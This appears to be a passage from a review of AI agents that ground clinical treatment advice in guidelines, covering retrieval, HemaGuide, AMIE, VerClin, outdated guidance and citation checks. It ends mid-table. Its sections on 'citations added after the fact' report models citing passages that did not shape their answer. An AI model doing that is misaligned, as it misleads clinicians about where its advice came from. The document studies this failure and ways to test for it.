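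Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, combined the two methods to search the German guideline on oral cavity carcinoma. Their software merged the two rankings by giving each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. A passage in third place on both lists gets 2/63, or 0.0317 points, slightly more than the 0.0307 points for a passage that is first on one list and tenth on the other. A second model then reranked the top 20. A reranking model processes the question and the passage together, which is slower than processing them separately, as an embedding model does, but can detect finer differences. The top five passages went into the prompt. This search had a recall of 92 percent, measured against the sections that the researchers had marked as relevant.

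### Similar passages that do not apply

A passage on the same subject as the question can get a high similarity score even when the patient doesn't meet the passage's conditions. In NICE's pneumonia table, the rows for low-severity and moderate-severity disease with a penicillin allergy use nearly the same words, so both will score highly for a patient with mild pneumonia. A record that says "no penicillin allergy" also shares most of its wording with the rows for allergic patients. The search may also miss the instruction to use another guideline if sepsis is suspected, which may decide the case but has little in common with a question about antibiotics for pneumonia.

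Vach and colleagues found many errors of this kind. They examined the 50 wrong answers that four models gave with retrieved text and traced 40 to retrieval. Sometimes the search confused carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear the artery, with stenting, which holds the artery open with a small tube. Others came from tables that the software had made unreadable or from information scattered over several places. Only eight wrong answers came from a model misreading adequate text, such as the age threshold for hemicraniectomy, an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve pressure after a stroke.

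Reranking can reduce confusion between similar passages, but it cannot recover a condition that the first search missed. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) addresses this problem by storing a guideline as a graph. Each unit holds one recommendation, decision step or clinical scenario. Links between units record relations that separate passages do not show, such as when a recommendation applies, which treatment depends on another and when to escalate care. A search can then follow a link from the antibiotic row to the sepsis exception even though their wording differs.

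### Whole documents and condensed excerpts

Putting the whole guideline in the prompt keeps every exception, provided the agent has picked the right document, but the model then has to find the relevant branch among recommendations for other patient groups, severity levels and stages of treatment. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven Gemini models with the full text of the correct guideline and with a structured extract of the section relevant to the question, such as treatment. Every model answered better with the extract, and the difference tended to be larger for the smaller models. With the extract, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the reference plan in 96.2 percent of cases, compared with 83.1 percent without any guideline text.

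The test probably exaggerates the advantage of extracts. The researchers generated the patient cases from the same extracted records, so each extract contained little beyond what its case was about. They also matched each extract to the type of question in advance. In practice, an agent has to choose the section itself and may leave out an exception that appears elsewhere. Even in this test, some of the remaining errors occurred because the answer depended on another section. In others, the model delayed an action that the guideline required immediately, or relied on a striking symptom instead of the guideline's numerical threshold.

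### HemaGuide: one flowchart for each disease

Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, make the guideline short enough to fit whole in the prompt, so standard cases need no passage search. Their agent, HemaGuide, drafts recommendations for a tumour board, a meeting of specialists that decides how to treat individual cancer patients. HemaGuide covers blood cancers such as leukaemia, lymphoma and myeloma. The researchers stored the treatment pathways as plain-text flowcharts, drawn mainly from European guidelines and the hospital's own protocols and organised by disease, risk group and line of treatment. A separate function compares the local flowcharts with the source websites and alerts users to updates.

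For each patient, a language model first turns the hospital's Word document into a case record with nine sections and identifies the disease. Rules in ordinary code then work out the risk group from the genetic findings, because the group written in the notes may be missing or out of date. Further model calls restate the clinical question with the relevant history and label the case, for instance as a first diagnosis or a relapse. The agent then sends the case to one of three modes:

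| Mode | Cases it is meant for | What the model receives besides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | First diagnoses with a standard risk profile | The complete flowchart for the disease |
| Advanced | Cases that go beyond the standard pathway | The flowchart, a summary of similar past cases and a summary of published research |
| Molecular | Cases with molecular genetic results | An assessment of each gene variant, with published research on those likely to drive the cancer |

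Software sends any case with molecular genetic results to molecular mode. For other cases, a language model chooses a mode after reading the case and a description of each mode.

In guideline mode, the model is prompted to follow the flowchart and list the nodes it passed through to reach its recommendation. For example, for a patient with suspected classical Hodgkin lymphoma at stage IIB or higher, the model followed the hospital's flowchart to BrECADD, a six-drug combination, with PET scans to determine the number of treatment cycles. The tumour board made the same decision.

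This design guarantees that the whole flowchart reaches the model, but does not ensure that the model follows it. A clinician can use the list of nodes to retrace the path and find errors. But the model writes that list, and it can name a node correctly while misjudging whether the patient meets the node's condition. If the model identifies the wrong disease at the start, the software loads the wrong flowchart, and the list of nodes will still look orderly.

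The mode determines how far the recommendation rests on a guideline. Advanced mode searches more than 2,000 earlier tumour board cases for patients with similar histories. The software discards cases with a cosine similarity below 0.7, a threshold the researchers set by trial and have not formally calibrated, and another model call reranks the rest. The final prompt still includes the flowchart, but the model weighs it against the hospital's treatment of other patients and the findings of recent studies. The extra evidence is justified because, in a small test, the flowcharts alone were enough for all five standard cases but only one of the five advanced ones. Still, a clinician reading an answer from advanced mode should not assume that a guideline recommends the treatment.

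### AMIE: several whole guidelines at once

Google's AMIE handles a much wider range of conditions, so one flowchart per disease would be impractical. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) divided the work between two agents. A fast dialogue agent talks to the patient, while a slower management agent takes up to about a minute to read guidelines and write the plan.

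The management agent had a library of 627 documents, 527 from NICE and 100 from *BMJ Best Practice*. They came to 10.5 million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, but the Gemini model could take in only two million at once. The agent therefore wrote up to five search queries for each patient, and software compared them with embeddings of each document's title and a summary prepared in advance. The best matches, about six complete guidelines on average, filled 256,000 tokens of the prompt. Palepu and colleagues preferred this to passage search because it keeps each document intact, avoids a chain of retrieval steps that can accumulate errors, and lets the model combine guidelines for a patient with several diseases.

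The agent drafted four plans from this material and merged them into one. For each plan it had to analyse the patient, set objectives, and list the steps with citations, in that order. The software enforced this structure by blocking any output that did not fit a format it had built from the retrieved guidelines. This can prevent the model from leaving out a section or citing a document that wasn't retrieved, but it can't ensure that the cited document supports the step.

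The researchers compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors in 100 simulated cases, each with three text-chat visits. Patient actors went through every case twice, once with AMIE and once with a doctor. Both could search the same library, which included the guidelines on which the cases were based. Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE then rated them:

| Share of plans rated favourably | Visit | AMIE | Doctors |
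|---|---|---|---|
| Selected applicable guidelines | 1 | 92% | 76% |
| Treatment agreed with the guidelines | 1 | 89% | 75% |
| | 2 | 91% | 76% |
| | 3 | 93% | 81% |
| Treatment supported by a guideline reference | 1 | 98% | 86% |
| | 2 | 100% | 87% |
| | 3 | 100% | 88% |

AMIE had no clear advantage in selecting guidelines at the second and third visits. Its high scores for references are unsurprising, since its output format had a place for them and the doctors had to add theirs by hand. The gap between AMIE and the doctors in treatment is more informative, but it does not show what the guidelines contributed, because the study did not compare the doctors with a version of AMIE that lacked the guidelines.

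In the same paper, Palepu and colleagues did test AMIE and doctors with and without source text, using 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines that they wrote from US and British drug references. Both AMIE and the doctors answered more accurately when they could consult the references. Part of AMIE's gain was built into the test, because the researchers kept only questions that Gemini needed the reference text to answer correctly. Even with the references, AMIE answered only 73.8 percent of the easier questions correctly.

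### VerClin: matching conditions before wording

HemaGuide and AMIE both let the model decide whether the text applies to the patient. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) moves part of that decision into an ordinary program. In its system, VerClin, a language model converts each piece of guidance into formal triggers, conditions that make it relevant, and hard exclusions, which rule it out. Triggers can be strong, moderate or weak. The model also turns the patient's case into a list of facts, recording whom each fact concerns, when it applied and which words support it.

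The program then compares the two and marks each condition as entailed, contradicted, both (when the evidence conflicts) or unknown. Suppose suspected sepsis were a hard exclusion in the guidance on mild pneumonia with a penicillin allergy. If the record said the doctor suspected sepsis, the program would reject the guidance, even if its wording closely fitted the case. If the record didn't mention sepsis, the guidance would still match, because an unknown exclusion does not cancel a trigger that the program has proved. This keeps the program from discarding relevant advice when the notes are incomplete, but someone still has to ask about sepsis.

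Many conditions are worded too loosely for a program to evaluate. When an unknown condition could change the result, VerClin has a language model judge it from the evidence in the case. The program then recalculates the match, so the formal part of the system still relies on a model's judgment about the patient.

Several copies of a language model, each assigned a specialty such as cardiology, then rate whether the matched guidance applies to the case. VerClin keeps guidance that at least one copy rates as fully or partly applicable. It kept about nine tenths of the matches, but no clinician checked whether the rejections were right.

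VerClin then sorts the accepted guidance by the sum of its clinical priority rank (0 for critical to 3 for low) and its trigger rank (0 for strong to 2 for weak), lowest first. Fan and colleagues illustrate why with a 52-year-old man who has chest tightness, a normal first heart test and a sore calf after a 13-hour flight. The evidence for a blood clot in the lung is weak, but missing one could kill him, so guidance on clots should appear near the top. The final model, GPT-5.2, receives the guidance with an instruction to include it in the answer, but no program checks whether the answer includes it.

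The researchers compared VerClin with ordinary retrieval of the five most similar passages from the same collection:

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med (selected tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning, no guidance | 40.4 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with five retrieved passages | 45.7 | 69.9 | 90.5 |
| VerClin | 50.4 | 74.4 | 90.5 |

These results provide little evidence of how well VerClin would work with a hospital's guidelines. The collection came from guidance and scoring criteria supplied with the benchmarks, not from published clinical guidelines, and the researchers corrected the system using its failures on the same benchmarks they then reported results for. They acknowledge that the scores measure "fitted benchmark performance". How much the formal logic contributed is also unclear. On HealthBench Professional, removing the model's judgements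 on unknown conditions lowered the score by 8.65 points, but removing the system's core of formally typed facts raised it by 0.54.

### Answers with and without guideline text

Asking a model the same questions with and without guideline text is the clearest way to measure what the text adds. When Vach and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini on 85 neurovascular questions, correct answers rose from 20.0 to 57.6 percent with the text, and wrong answers fell from 32.9 to 15.3 percent. (The rest were inaccurate but not harmful.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with retrieved text, at 70.6 percent correct. These models are old, and newer ones do better even without guideline text.

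Vollmer and colleagues tested five more recent models on 50 questions about oral cavity carcinoma and later added 25 questions. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, compared each answer with a reference answer from the guideline and scored its accuracy from 1 to 5. It also flagged hallucinations, meaning claims that were invented or contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy, first 50 questions | Accuracy, 25 further questions | Answers with hallucinations, first 50 |
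|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 3.28 → 4.52 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 3.80 → 5.00 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 3.32 → 4.56 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 3.68 → 4.92 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.18 → 4.48 | 4.08 → 4.72 | 28% → 4% |

Across all five models, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 42 to 4 percent. On the first 50 questions, the accuracy gains of the two strongest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-chat, were small enough to be due to chance, but both improved clearly on the researchers' additional questions. That improvement makes the researchers' conclusion, that retrieval mainly improves the accuracy of weaker models, less certain. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct guideline section directly, its accuracy reached 4.96 and the judge found no hallucinations, so better retrieval could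 still raise its score.

The researchers also asked three surgeons to rate the answers without telling them which models had used the guideline. Even after software had removed the citations, the surgeons correctly guessed which models had used it 98.5 percent of the time, so expectations could have influenced their ratings. The automated judge's ratings largely matched theirs and may have the same bias. Retrieval cut the average answer from 484 to 264 words, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. A more basic limitation is that the guideline was also the answer key. Only five of the first 50 questions described a patient, while 22 asked for facts, so the study mostly shows that models reproduce a guideline more faithfully when they have access to it.

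In *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026) recorded a hospital's breast cancer team re-enacting discussions of past cases. Their system transcribed the discussion, summarised each patient and retrieved five recommendations from 177 pages of NICE guidelines. The researchers report that without the guideline text, models gave incomplete plans and cited guidelines that did not support those plans. They judged this by reading the outputs and did not measure the difference.

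The researchers did measure how often the models agreed with the team, but in only six cases. Of the interventions the team had chosen from a list of 66, MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, answered yes to 32 percent and ChatGPT-5.2 to 14 percent. Both models could also answer "not enough information", and counting those answers as yes raises the figures to 83 and 91 percent. A breast cancer plan can combine surgery, radiotherapy and several drugs, so five passages may not cover it. The researchers list the fixed number of passages among the system's limitations.

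Extra text sometimes changes very little, as Shen and colleagues found with their short guideline excerpts. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that web search improved the plans by only 0.8 percentage points on average. On US cases chosen because practice differs between regions, it lowered the score by 0.4 points. The models probably already knew US practice well. Search added 4.2 points on the international versions of those cases, where the models knew less.

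An agent with an out-of-date guideline library can give worse advice than the same model without one. Bergamaschi and colleagues gave models either the current edition of a guideline or the one it had replaced. The current edition raised the share of plans that followed the new advice by 15.0 percentage points on average, while the old one pushed every model well below its score with no guideline. A document for the wrong region had the same effect. In each case the models followed the text they were given, as a grounded agent should. Even the correct document did not guarantee a correct plan. With the full text for the right region, the models averaged 82.4 percent on US cases and 77.0 percent on international ones.

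## Forbidding the model to use its own medical knowledge

Even with the right guideline in the prompt, a language model can fill in a drug or dose from its training. Developers often try to prevent this by telling the model to use only the supplied text. No model could follow that instruction literally, because reading a guideline and a patient's record requires medical knowledge. The ban makes sense only for treatment content, and a prompt can't enforce it. Software can check whether the content of an answer appears in a source, but not whether the model took it from there.

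### What the ban can cover

A treatment agent draws on the model's training in four ways. Suppose the record of a patient with mild pneumonia includes the note "came out in hives on Augmentin, mother has asthma". The model has to understand everyday language such as "came out in hives". It has to read the note as a clinician would, taking the hives as a sign of allergy and the asthma as the mother's. It has to link terms, recognising that Augmentin is a brand of co-amoxiclav, which contains a penicillin, so the advice for penicillin allergy applies. Finally, it could supply the treatment content itself, such as the drug, dose, duration or order of treatments.

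Of the four abilities, supplying treatment content is the only one a developer can forbid outright. An agent without the other three couldn't match a patient to a recommendation at all, because no guideline lists every brand name or every way of describing a rash. But the agent can take treatment content from the guideline, which exists to provide it. Treatment content is also easier to check, because a developer can search the supplied passages for "doxycycline 200 mg", while no simple comparison shows whether the model understood the note about hives.

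The permitted uses of the model's medical knowledge can still cause harm. If a patient is allergic to Augmentin and the model fails to recognize that it contains a penicillin, the model will pick the guideline row for patients without an allergy and quote the correct dose of amoxicillin. Developers can reduce this risk by having an ordinary program look up brand names in a drug dictionary and by having the clinician confirm the facts that determine the recommendation.

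Linking terms and supplying treatment are sometimes hard to separate. For example, a hospital protocol might recommend "a macrolide" without naming a drug. Recognising clarithromycin as a macrolide is term linking, but writing "clarithromycin 500 mg twice daily" adds a choice of drug and a dose that the protocol doesn't contain. A workable rule is that the agent may use its own knowledge to match the patient's record to a recommendation, but not to add to the recommendation. The agent would then answer "a macrolide", cite the protocol and point out that it specifies neither drug nor dose. This is less convenient for the clinician than a full prescription, but it makes clear which decisions the protocol doesn't cover.

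### Why an instruction is not enough

A language model uses the prompt and the parameters set in training to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. An instruction such as "use only the guideline below" changes the prompt but not the parameters. It usually makes the guideline's wording more likely, but the learned associations between pneumonia and particular drugs remain and can still influence the answer.

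Changing the model's parameters instead can damage it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* reports tests of two editing methods that replace outdated cancer knowledge by altering a small part of a model. With Qwen3-4B, one method raised accuracy in cancer staging by 6.2 percentage points and the other by 0.3. But the score on HealthBench Professional, which tests the model on clinicians' chat tasks, fell from 0.247 to 0.099 and 0.087. These methods replace facts rather than erase them, so the results are only indirect evidence about erasure. Still, deleting all treatment knowledge might well remove some of the reading ability that the agent needs.

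The model also can't reliably sort its knowledge by date. When Guan and colleagues asked about superseded editions by year, models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate as they were on current guidance. The researchers also took guidelines that had been revised once and asked whether the old and new statements were valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers switched from the old statement to the new one in the year of the revision, as they should have, for 3.6 percent of the revisions. For another 12.7 percent, it always preferred the newer statement, which would be good enough for treating patients today. For 78 percent, its answers followed no coherent pattern. An instruction to "ignore guidance from before 2025" therefore relies on a skill the model mostly lacks.

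On questions about current guidance, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7 to 85.3 percent with one set of search tools, ToolUniverse, but fell to 76.6 percent with another, Biomni. In one failure, the search found the right guideline, but the prompt also contained web pages that conflicted with it, and the model chose the wrong answer. A developer who wants the model to follow the guideline should therefore keep competing documents out of the prompt, as well as telling the model which document to prefer.

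### What happens when a guideline changes

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested what models do with an old recommendation and the evidence that replaces it. They started from the guideline histories collected by Guan and colleagues and kept pairs of editions in which the later one clearly replaced the earlier one and both full texts were available. GPT-5 listed the changes in each pair, then separately rechecked every change against both texts. This left 1,709 revisions from 275 guideline histories. They included 541 new recommendations, 75 removals and 73 replacements, and most of the others changed a dose, a threshold, a test, the group of patients or the strength of the advice.

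The researchers set up three conditions. In one, the model received only the clinical topic, and in another it also received the old recommendation. The main results come from the third condition, in which the model received the old recommendation, the relevant evidence from the new edition and the years of both, with a request to update the advice. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer reflected the change, whether it was clinically correct and whether it included every clinically important part of the revision. Five of the 14 models are shown here:

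| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Every model recognised far more changes than it fully included. The gap was 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, and 32.3 for Qwen3-4B, which the researchers studied in most detail. Two physicians who reviewed 300 answers found a similar gap. They judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong, so the omissions often mattered clinically.

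Qwen3-4B's answers fell short of the full revision in 41.5 percent of cases, but they kept superseded guidance in only 5.9 percent, or about 100 answers. In 4.5 percent, they combined incompatible parts of the old and new versions. More common problems included a missing condition, the wrong strength of advice or the wrong group of patients. The model kept old guidance most often when a revision adjusted existing advice, at 10.7 percent for changes in strength and 10.6 percent for extensions to more patients, compared with 3.0 percent for new recommendations.

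Zeng and colleagues then gave Qwen3-4B a stronger instruction to put the new evidence above any conflicting or outdated advice:

| Qwen3-4B's answers | Standard instruction | Stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kept superseded guidance | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Mixed old and new | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Included the whole change | 58.5% | 59.3% |

The instruction reduced the number of answers that kept old guidance by roughly a quarter. The small rise in complete answers could be due to chance. Qwen3-4B is a small model and ran without its reasoning mode, so a stronger model might respond differently.

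The study can't show how much of the old content came from training, because the old recommendation was also in the prompt and the model may have copied it from there. The practical lesson for an agent's developer is to remove replaced editions from the guideline library. But old advice can also reach the prompt through the patient's record, for instance in a specialist's letter from several years ago, which the developer can't just delete.

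An older benchmark, DriftMedQA, tested whether models reject outdated advice as reliably as they accept current advice. For *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. They turned these into 4,290 patient scenarios and tested seven models on them. GPT-4o endorsed current advice 90 percent of the time but rejected the outdated version only 39.5 percent of the time. A general tendency to agree would produce this pattern, since a model that endorsed everything would score 100 percent on current advice and 0 percent on outdated advice.

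Retrieval made two small models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B, worse at rejecting the outdated advice, even though the retrieved text was current. Retrieval worked best when combined with extra training that taught the models to prefer current recommendations. These models are all old now, and the researchers invented the outdated advice instead of taking it from earlier guidelines, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

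### Following the text too faithfully

A model can also rely on the supplied text when its own knowledge should have made it stop. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi et al., 2026) collected 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, along with the clinical trials needed to answer them. It then replaced the treatment's name, in both the question and the trials, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic or illegal substance. It tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

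Without the trials, the models answered "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments. With the trials, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatment, even when the "treatment" was a poison. One model explained a SIM card in a trial as a type of flat, possibly absorbable material. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little, as replacing the treatment then raised the average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

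The test somewhat exaggerates the danger, because its questions asked what the studies showed, not what a patient should receive. A model that reported the altered results was partly doing what the questions asked. But a guideline-grounded agent is also instructed to follow its source text, so it could repeat a misprinted dose in the same way.

These results fit those of Bergamaschi and colleagues, whose models gave worse plans when they received an outdated guideline. Models seem to follow a passage that answers the question directly, whether or not it is right. Trained knowledge is probably a bigger risk when the passage omits a point, covers it only partly or conflicts with another document. An instruction to "use the guideline" also gives the model the least guidance in those situations.

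### Citations added after the fact

An agent can cite the correct passage without having used it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it. The last condition fails when the model answers from its training and then attaches a passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. A model that would have recommended amoxicillin for mild pneumonia anyway can cite the NICE table correctly, and the reader cannot tell that the table did not influence the answer. If NICE then changes the drug, the model may go on recommending amoxicillin and cite a passage that merely mentions it.

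Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for support afterwards. The guideline system SafeLLM also drafts an answer from memory, but uses the draft as a search aid. This is acceptable under the ban as long as no treatment content passes from the draft into the final answer.

To measure post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues had the model Command R+ answer general-knowledge questions with citations. They then copied a few words of each answer into a different passage and asked the question again. If the model now cited that passage for the same statement, it was probably matching words instead of tracking where the statement came from. This happened in 57 percent of cases when the altered passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12 percent when it was random.

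Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found problems with this calculation. The earlier study counted only answers in which the copied words reappeared, and it had no comparison without the copied words. Khan and Bhuyan scored every answer and added that comparison. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After they copied four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

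On three question sets based on Wikipedia, 9.1 to 14.8 percent of the cited sentences moved to the altered passage in this way, compared with 2.9 percent on a set based on web pages. Three search agents, which other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, showed no improvement. The test would have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

The results show that a well-formed citation is weak evidence that the model used the source. A citation that moves does not prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read the answer in the original passage and then picked the wrong source, and the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words. The tests also used general questions, and Khan and Bhuyan's models were small, so the rate for guideline agents could be higher or lower.

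### Three tests of whether the guideline matters

Agreement with the guideline does not show that the agent relied on it. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring accuracy without any documents and again with only the correct ones. If the model does well without documents, a high score with them is a poor measure of retrieval. For instance, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched most of Bergamaschi and colleagues' reference plans without any guideline text, so most of its correct plans with the text could also have come from training.

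The simplest way to test the ban is to remove the guideline. An agent under a strict ban should then decline to recommend anything, and if it still recommends amoxicillin with a dose, the ban has failed. Zoller and colleagues removed all the sources in part of their evaluation of HemaGuide. The underlying model then matched the tumour board in none of 15 cases, including the five standard ones for which the flowcharts alone were enough, so the flowcharts changed the answers.

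Another test alters one recommendation. In a test copy of the guideline, the developer changes "5 days" to "6 days" and runs the same case again. An answer of six days follows the source, while five days points to trained knowledge or to an unaltered copy elsewhere in the prompt. The developer therefore has to change every copy, including those in summaries and tables. Small, plausible changes work best, because a careful agent should question an absurd dose. (The patient-edit test of MedGuideX works the other way round, changing the patient and keeping the guideline.)

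A developer can also delete only the passage that the agent cited. The agent should then decline or find another passage that contains the same advice. If it recommends the same dose and cites a passage that doesn't mention that dose, the agent didn't base its decision on the citation.

All three tests need a comparison run in which nothing changes, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. HemaGuide, for example, writes its final recommendation at a temperature of 0.3, which allows some random variation. Khan and Bhuyan's study shows how a high citation rate can mislead without this comparison. In one version of their test, Qwen2.5-7B cited the altered passage in 79 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the set of questions. Without the added words, the figure was 100 percent, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited for something else.

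### Two measures of compliance

Developers can summarise such tests with two numbers. The source-following rate is F = a/n, where n is the number of cases with an altered recommendation and a is the number of answers that give the altered content. The unsupported-content rate is U = u/m, where m is the number of answers checked and u is the number containing any treatment content that no supplied passage supports.

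Here is an invented set of five cases, each with one altered passage:

| Altered passage | Agent's answer | Follows the alteration | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin for 6 days (was 5) | Amoxicillin for 6 days | Yes | No |
| Doxycycline for 6 days (was 5) | Doxycycline for 5 days | No | Yes |
| Clarithromycin for 6 days (was 5) | Clarithromycin for 6 days, plus prednisolone | Yes | Yes |
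| Erythromycin three times a day (was four) | Erythromycin three times a day | Yes | No |
| Amoxicillin 5 g per dose (was 500 mg) | No recommendation; asks the clinician to check the dose | No | No |

Three of the five answers follow the altered text, so F = 3/5, or 60 percent. Two contain unsupported treatment content, so U = 2/5, or 40 percent. The rates add up to 100 percent only by coincidence, since the clarithromycin answer counts towards both and the refusal towards neither. A developer should report refusals separately, because it is right to question a tenfold dose.

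Both measures are necessary. An agent that ignored the guideline but remembered it perfectly would have an unsupported-content rate of zero on ordinary cases, because every drug and dose it named would appear in the source. Only a case with an altered recommendation would show that the agent was answering from memory. The source-following rate, however, can miss additions such as the prednisolone.

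Neither measure detects when the model chooses from memory among options the guideline allows. If the agent names doxycycline and omits NICE's alternative, clarithromycin, because doxycycline was more common in its training data, the guideline fully supports the treatment but not the choice of it over clarithromycin. The agent can avoid this by presenting both options and leaving the decision to the clinician.

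A real test needs many more cases. If a developer checks 100 independent answers and finds no unsupported content, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. (The usual approximation for the upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is 3 divided by the number of answers.)

A program can enforce part of the ban by blocking any drug or dose that doesn't appear in the supplied passages. However, a dose that passes this check may still be meant for a different patient group.

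### Safety knowledge that the guideline leaves out

A strict ban can also suppress correct and important knowledge. Suppose a hospital's pneumonia protocol offers clarithromycin and doesn't mention statins, and the patient takes simvastatin to lower cholesterol. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, and the combination can cause severe muscle damage. This interaction probably appears many times in the training data of most large models. An agent that may use only the protocol would still have to recommend clarithromycin without mentioning the interaction, although a careful pharmacist would object at once. Mo and colleagues show how readily models accept a dangerous text when the prompt supplies one, which strengthens the case against a strict ban.

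The best solution is to let the agent raise its own medical knowledge as a separate warning. The recommendation would still come from the protocol, with its citation. The agent could add, under a label such as "not from the guideline", that clarithromycin may interact with the patient's simvastatin and that someone should check before prescribing. Software can keep the two apart by giving each its own output field. Where a hospital has a drug-interaction database, an ordinary program can look up the combination and cite the entry in the warning.

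Models that give warnings from memory often warn when a safety rule doesn't apply. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models on cases where changing the patient's details made a safety rule apply or stop applying. On average, the models were right 57.7 percent of the time when the rule began to apply but only 37.1 percent when it stopped applying. Medical models often kept a plausible risk but widened its threshold, missed an exception or made the recommended action stronger. An agent with a free warning field could therefore produce many needless warnings, and clinicians may stop reading them. A developer can limit the field to serious risks and require the agent to name the fact in the record that triggered each warning.

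The agent also needs a limit on what it may propose in this field. "Check for an interaction with simvastatin" is a warning, but "Give doxycycline instead" is treatment content, which the agent may write only if a supplied passage lists doxycycline as an option for this patient.

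## Quoting the guideline word for word and checking the quotation

A program can check a verbatim quotation by matching it to the stored copy of the guideline. A citation alone is weaker evidence, because a model can attach one to a statement that came from elsewhere. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by van Dort and Heuss that confirmed this. A match proves that the quoted words are in the guideline, but not that they apply to the patient or that the agent has quoted enough of the text.

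### Quoting from memory

Belligoli, Bitterman and Miller (2025), in *Do They Really Know?*, tested whether models could quote cancer guidelines from memory. They gave four models 50 invented breast cancer cases and asked for a treatment recommendation along with the exact guideline text behind it. They then classified each reference by hand as exact, paraphrased or hallucinated. No model produced a word-for-word quotation, but many of the references were accurate paraphrases. The table shows how often they reflected the content of guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO):

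| Model | NCCN | ASCO | ESMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 64% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 28% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 68% | 84% |

A model may be able to recite a sentence that appeared many times in its training data, but it usually has to reconstruct a guideline recommendation from the gist. The reconstruction can change "consider" to "should", and a reader who sees it in quotation marks can't tell that the wording has changed. These four models are several generations old, and newer ones may recite more accurately, but the only way to check their wording is to open the guideline. An agent that has the guideline can quote from it directly.

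### SafeLLM: four ways to extract guideline text

Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, compared four ways of answering clinical questions with text taken from a guideline. In each one, the model first picks a single guideline from a list of topics. The methods then differ in what the model does with the text and in whether anything enforces the wording:

| Method | The model's task | Exact wording |
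|---|---|---|
| Copy | Copy the fewest lines that fully answer the question | Requested |
| Line numbers | List the numbers of all lines that may be relevant, which a program then prints | Guaranteed |
| Draft, then extract | Answer from memory, then copy every guideline sentence that supports, adds to or corrects the draft | Requested |
| Safety labels | Copy the fewest sentences that answer the question, and label each as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical | Requested |

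The researchers tested the methods on three sets of documents. The first contained short acute care protocols from University College London Hospital (UCLH), averaging 746 words, with 96 questions such as when to send a second blood test for a suspected heart attack. The second contained documents from Somerset NHS Trust on emergencies in cancer care, averaging 3,153 words, with 50 questions. The third contained ten NICE guidelines, averaging 5,224 words, with 500 patient scenarios that GPT-4o-mini generated and experts reviewed.

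The researchers scored each answer by comparing its words with those of a reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the agent's answer, so it falls when the agent leaves something out. Precision is the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference answer, so it falls when the agent adds extra text. The table gives recall first, then precision. The model was GPT-OSS-120B for the two hospitals and GPT-5-mini for NICE.

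| Method | UCLH | Somerset | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 83% / 79% | 53% / 42% | 89% / 59% |
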